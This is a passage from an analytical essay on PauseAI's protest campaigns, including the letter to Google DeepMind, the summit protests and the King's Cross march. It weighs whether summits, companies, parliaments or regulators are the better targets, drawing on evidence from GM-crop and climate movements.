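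After the protest, PauseAI's volunteers emailed their representatives, and on 29 August the group published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. It has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The letter repeats the three demands and rejects the "experimental" label, arguing that if anyone on the internet can use a system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It slightly overstates the delay before the first model card, which came 22 days after the release rather than a month.

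In reply, Google told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, so this answered the question Google had left open in April. But Google did not say when the institute had run its tests, and half of the complaint was about timing. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so British government testers could not have found a problem before the public got the model.

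A couple of months later, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. *One Year of PauseAI UK* mentions this without quite claiming credit. The letter may have helped, but Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so it may simply have returned to its earlier practice.

In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers mounted, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). PauseAI had been protesting against his company since 2023, but nothing connects the proposal to the group's campaign, and the group wants an international agency, not an American one.

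### Paris, New Delhi and a march in King's Cross

PauseAI again called protests in several countries before the Paris summit of February 2025, and groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined for the first time. In London, about 20 people gathered in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February, no more than before the Seoul summit. They wanted the leaders in Paris to agree an "AI Pause Treaty". As Westminster Extra reported, a draft of the summit's statement had already leaked and contained very little on safety, and Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, did not attend.

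Political opinion had moved away from PauseAI's position. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign even a general statement supporting open, inclusive and ethical AI.

The organiser of PauseAI UK says turnout in London was low because he was busy and put far less work into this protest than into others. He finds that attendance always depends strongly on the hours spent organising. If so, one small crowd is poor evidence that people had lost interest in summits.

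PauseAI timed its petition and emails to policymakers for the New Delhi summit of 16 to 20 February 2026, but scheduled the Brussels demonstration for three days after the summit ended. It combined the demonstration with two days of training for organisers and a conference inside the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, a member of the parliament, told the conference that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act could be extended to models that companies use only internally.

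PauseAI held its largest protest so far on 28 February 2026, when about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. The march was not connected to a summit. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI is already causing. At Bletchley, campaigners with those concerns had been competing with PauseAI for ministers' attention.

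The figure of 300 is PauseAI UK's estimate, which the organiser admits is very rough because the crowd was too long to see all at once. Pull the Plug estimated 500. The two groups were present in about equal numbers, so a sceptical commenter on *One Year of PauseAI UK* credited PauseAI with only 150 of the marchers. The organiser thought this a bit low, since many people had come for both causes. If 150 is right, PauseAI's following had grown only modestly since the DeepMind protest eight months earlier, and the coalition accounted for much of the rest.

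In London, about 20 people protested before each of two summits, over 100 were expected outside one company, and about 300 marched past several. The difference may not be due to targeting companies instead of summits. The organiser had neglected the Paris protest, the DeepMind protest came in the same month as an international conference, and two organisations were behind the march. AI had also become far more capable between the protests, and PauseAI UK expects such advances to be the main source of its growth.

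The coalition also widened the range of speeches. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes stops along the route where PauseAI's leaders spoke about the risk of extinction and other speakers raised different complaints. One was Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices. She spoke about holding technology monopolies to the law and hardly mentioned AI.

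## Is a summit the right place to protest?

PauseAI's best evidence for targeting summits is the first summit itself, which PauseAI says Britain announced "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". If that small protest did bring about the summit, the strategy would need little further defence.

### The five-weeks claim

The dates are wrong. Five weeks before the announcement of 7 June 2023 is 3 May, but the earliest protest on PauseAI's own list, at Google DeepMind, began only 19 days before the announcement. The list might be missing an older protest, but that seems unlikely, since whoever compiled it included even two events marked "not officially PauseAI". Five weeks fits the group's founding better than it fits any protest, so perhaps someone counted from then.

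The protests came before the 7 June announcement, but so did many other things in the preceding weeks, so the timing alone doesn't show that the protests prompted it. Crediting them would require some sign that ministers had noticed them, or a reason to think Britain would not have acted otherwise, and neither has turned up.

Ministers explained their reasons for hosting the summit in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), without mentioning protesters. They cited the experts' one-sentence warning of the week before, and mentioned the G7 leaders' talks in Hiroshima and Sunak's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of the rest is about Britain's standing: third in the world in AI, 50,000 jobs, and freedom to move faster outside the EU.

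Governments rarely thank protesters, so the omission proves little, but the timing is stronger evidence. The Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that by 27 May Sunak was already under pressure from his own MPs to host an annual summit and put Britain at the forefront. That was four days after the Brussels protest, and the MPs had probably begun discussing the idea before it.

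If protest had any influence, it most likely came from a demonstration that PauseAI does not claim as its own. On 24 May protesters gathered at University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking on a world tour. The BBC, TIME and The Verge covered the protest, so worried citizens were in the news while Sunak was meeting AI executives. That may have added a little to the pressure on him, but nobody has shown that it did.

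### What a summit offers a small group

There is a practical case for protesting at summits even if the five-weeks claim is wrong. Governments announce a summit months ahead, so volunteers in Melbourne and Ottawa can plan for the same week without much central organisation. Reporters are already writing about AI policy and need someone who disagrees with the official line. The ministers who would have to agree to a treaty are also together in one building.

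For a group of PauseAI's size, the shared date may be the most useful of these. A dozen people protesting outside an office in one city would barely make the local news, but in May 2024 a group that small was part of a protest in thirteen countries that TIME covered.

In 2023, Holly Elmore made a broader argument for protest, borrowing two terms from animal advocacy. The "inside game" is working within a system to change it, for instance by taking a job at an AI company or advising a minister. The "outside game" is pressuring it from outside. Elmore thought people worried about AI had played the inside game almost exclusively, because before ChatGPT the public would have dismissed the subject as science fiction.

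Elmore wanted moderates and radicals to work at the same time, as they do in campaigns for farm animals. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed the meat producer Tyson's investment in a start-up while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. Companies make promises to the moderates partly because they dislike what the radicals plan for them. Elmore argued that a public demand for a pause would similarly make licences and compulsory testing look moderate, and that it would put the burden on companies to show that their systems are safe. She thought protesters should tell legislators what the public wants and leave the drafting of policy to them.

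Later events give her argument some support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with real gains, including safety requirements in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Insiders had won both measures without the backing of many voters who would object to losing them.

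This argument applies to protest in general, though, and it fits a national legislature better than a summit. Voters can return to their own representative every month until the next election, but summit delegates go home after two days, and most of them answer to voters in other countries.

### No mandate, and a new host every time

The Bletchley summit was not convened to negotiate a treaty. The UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* (2023) said the talks would "explore and build consensus" on international action. Even the more ambitious announcement in June had mentioned only measures to evaluate and monitor risks. The Institute for Government (2023) saw the meeting as a discussion that governments could build on later, and asked whether Britain could lead a global response before working out its own.

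The Montreal Protocol, PauseAI's favourite precedent, built on the 1985 Vienna Convention, which required no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals but committed governments to cooperate and provided a way to add binding protocols. The UN Environment Programme then convened negotiators, who met in several rounds from December 1986. By the time delegates reached Montreal in September 1987, they had a draft to negotiate and instructions from their governments. A protester outside that meeting could have asked for a deeper cut, but the Bletchley summit had no draft treaty for protesters to try to improve.

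PauseAI can reply that every treaty starts with some meeting that has no mandate, and that Bletchley might have been an early step towards an AI equivalent of the Vienna Convention. That is fair, but such a meeting cannot grant a halt. It can decide to open negotiations by a certain date, so protesters should ask for that instead. Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI did ask ministers to begin treaty talks.

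The other difficulty, which PauseAI itself has complained about, is that each host sets its own agenda. France postponed its summit from November 2024 to February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks. The summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared worries about AI to the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail at the turn of the millennium. Months before the summit, PauseAI thought it was increasingly unlikely to lead to the regulation the group wanted.

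Officials who dislike a host's agenda can meet elsewhere. In November 2024 the American government brought together safety institutes from nine countries and the EU in San Francisco, and PauseAI suspected that disappointment with the French plans was one reason. China was absent, so that meeting was also unsuitable for starting a global treaty. A movement that schedules its protests around the summits has to accept whatever subject the next host prefers. But it can protest in its members' own capitals beforehand, as PauseAI did in 2024, while ministers still have time to press the host for a different agenda.

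### Too early, or too few friends?

Some critics think small protests are premature wherever they take place. In an online argument with PauseAI's supporters, one recalled two large campaigns, against the American internet copyright bill SOPA and against a new railway station in Stuttgart. As the critic remembered it, both drew crowds after heavy coverage rather than growing out of months of small protests. On this view, a protest movement that fails to grow for many months probably never will. An organiser admitted that the San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people. Another critic added that a small group cannot gather public feeling that does not yet exist, and that passers-by may associate unfamiliar protesters with vandals.

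PauseAI's defenders answered that the Stuttgart crowds drew on decades of environmental protest in southern Germany. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, an existing movement in Germany organised mass demonstrations, while the accident had little effect in countries without such a movement. If that is right, small protests are worth holding because they keep an organisation ready for a future shock, and a summit is a useful occasion to practise. But readiness is hard to test before the shock comes, and the critics' request for polling or other measurements went largely unanswered.

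The most detailed historical comparison is a study of the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on what social movements might teach AI protesters, so the history is more reliable than the lessons. The author disclosed having joined several AI protests.

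The campaign was successful. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets cleared their shelves, and from 1999 the EU stopped approving new crops for some years. The protests themselves were often small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The study found no demonstration of tens of thousands. (Scientists generally regard GM food as safe, so the case is evidence that protest can work, and no evidence that it works for good causes.)

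The campaigners against GM crops had two advantages that PauseAI lacks. They were lucky that mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had little to do with GM crops, made people uneasy about tampering with food and animals. They also had allies in the Green parties that sat in several national governments. In 2023 no governing party anywhere favoured an AI pause, and the study concluded that this outweighed every reason for optimism. Convincing politicians of the danger might not help, because those who expect powerful AI soon may be the most afraid that China will build it first.

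PauseAI has gained more supporters in parliaments since then, but not yet in government. The study is also relevant to whether summits are the right target. Campaigners against GM crops won country by country because each government could act without a treaty, and the resulting patchwork of bans led companies to support common European rules. PauseAI would say that France did not fall behind other countries by keeping out modified maize, whereas a country that stops training AI might. The study acknowledges this as the main difference between the cases, but considers a pause by the United States alone possible for a while because of American control over AI hardware.

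### Extinction or broken promises

When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind in 2025 over the Seoul commitments, one of its campaigners worried that the subject was too small. The campaigner had spent about a year at PauseAI's global organisation reconsidering its message. The original plan was to recruit people through whatever AI harm bothered them and expect them to start caring about extinction later, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The plan failed. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI but gained no supporters from it, and press campaigns about copyright did little better.

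The campaigner now wanted extinction to be "front-and-centre" in everything the group did. By that standard, the DeepMind protest was a compromise, because it focused on a broken promise that was recent and easy to prove but probably would not determine whether humanity survived. The protesters therefore kept bringing up extinction in their signs, speeches and even a comic sketch.

Research on messaging, however, suggests that warnings of extinction motivate people less than warnings about other AI harms. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14, the lowest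 score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest why extinction warnings may be less effective: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the story that relates to them.

The trial and the campaigner's experience are compatible. The trial measured whether people would do something about AI, while the campaigner was trying to get them to join a movement for a global halt. Someone can sign a petition about a data centre's water use and have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. The harms that move people most also tend to have local remedies. The same essay describes a small town in Pennsylvania where a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre, with no need for an international summit.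 Extinction is the harm that most plausibly requires a summit, but it also seems to be the hardest to draw a crowd with.

### Could the warning feed an arms race?

Unlike the earlier objections, which suppose that protest might achieve too little, Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) raises the fear that it will backfire. Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, counts PauseAI among the groups telling governments that AI could decide humanity's future. He argues that if the American government comes to believe this, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with powerful technologies for a century.

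Landau-Taylor thinks something like this has already happened once, with entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by an institute devoted to the dangers of AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help, because he expects governments to become less competent over time.

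Two readers answered the point about delay in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. One, commenting on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that delay gives time for technical research on alignment, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. The other, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, expected dangerous AI to cause lesser disasters first and thought slower progress would leave more time to respond to them. Neither commenter discussed the military.

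The UK Government's press release of June 2023 gives Landau-Taylor some support. It warned of danger to humanity and also promised £900 million for computing capacity, including one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Sunak seems to have taken AI's power as a reason for Britain to have more of it. Still, Landau-Taylor's argument is weaker against summits than against lobbying one government at a time. A minister who hears the warning alone has every reason to race, but rival governments that hear it together can at least discuss stopping jointly, provided that China and the United States both attend.

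### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how an AI protest affects public opinion or policy. Social Change Lab's main work on the subject is a report by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* They describe the movement as small, based mostly in rich countries, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They think protest could pressure companies and politicians, but they are judging from other movements.

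Most of the data comes from climate protests. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* found no fall in support for climate policies across three national surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after a period of disruption. In a randomised trial described in Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read an article about such protests were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Their support for climate policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, but fewer of them called themselves environmentalists, and their concern about climate change stayed the same. Disruption can draw attention to a cause while turning people against the activists, which researchers in Queensland call the "climate activist's dilemma", according to Anthropocene's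 *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

After Extinction Rebellion's London protests in April 2019, an experiment found that BBC reports increased support for activism, while *Daily Mail* reports reduced it. PauseAI therefore also depends on how editors present it, which it can't control.

These results apply only loosely to PauseAI. Its protests are lawful and block no roads, so they should cause less resentment, but they also get less attention. PauseAI also still has to explain the problem it is protesting about, whereas climate campaigners were reminding people of one they already knew about.

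### Companies, parliaments and regulators

Protesters can go to a company's office nearby and, since the Seoul summit, hold the company to written promises. Google eventually confirmed that British government testers had examined its model. Some activists think a lawful protest lasting an afternoon is still too gentle. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a week in 2025, told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

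Pressure from a company's own staff may be more effective. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it. But giving up one contract is far easier than leaving the race to build more powerful AI. Boycotts put little pressure on companies that lose money on their models and give many of them away. No company is likely to stop alone, so targeting one is a good way to seek transparency but a poor way to seek a halt.

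Parliaments can pass laws, and their members answer to voters. Emails from PauseAI UK's volunteers helped win cross-party support for the letter to Google. ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Both results suggest that a modest amount of direct contact can do a lot to persuade legislators, who hear far more from the other side. The same essay counts over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain for AI companies and their allies, and puts their advantage over all other voices at 8.7 to 1. However, parliamentarians who back safety measures are not committing to a pause, and they cannot sign a treaty.

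Mass campaigns also struggle to keep up with the technology. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the right rules keep changing, and that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level or a limit of 10^25 operations would now be stuck with unworkable demands. PauseAI's 2024 proposal contained both demands. The group has since revised its wording more than once, so it is less rigid than he fears, but it did so on a website, before it had millions of followers to persuade.

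National regulators may be the most neglected target, because they can act on a particular model at once. In June 2026 the American government issued an executive order on a voluntary scheme that would let it see the most advanced models before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

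Washington has used its power to take models off the market, which no summit has done. The withdrawal was brief, it covered the release of models and not their training, and nothing connects it to protesters. But it weakens the claim that a pause can only come through a summit. A movement that wants a treaty could reasonably ask Washington first to write down the rules for using this power.
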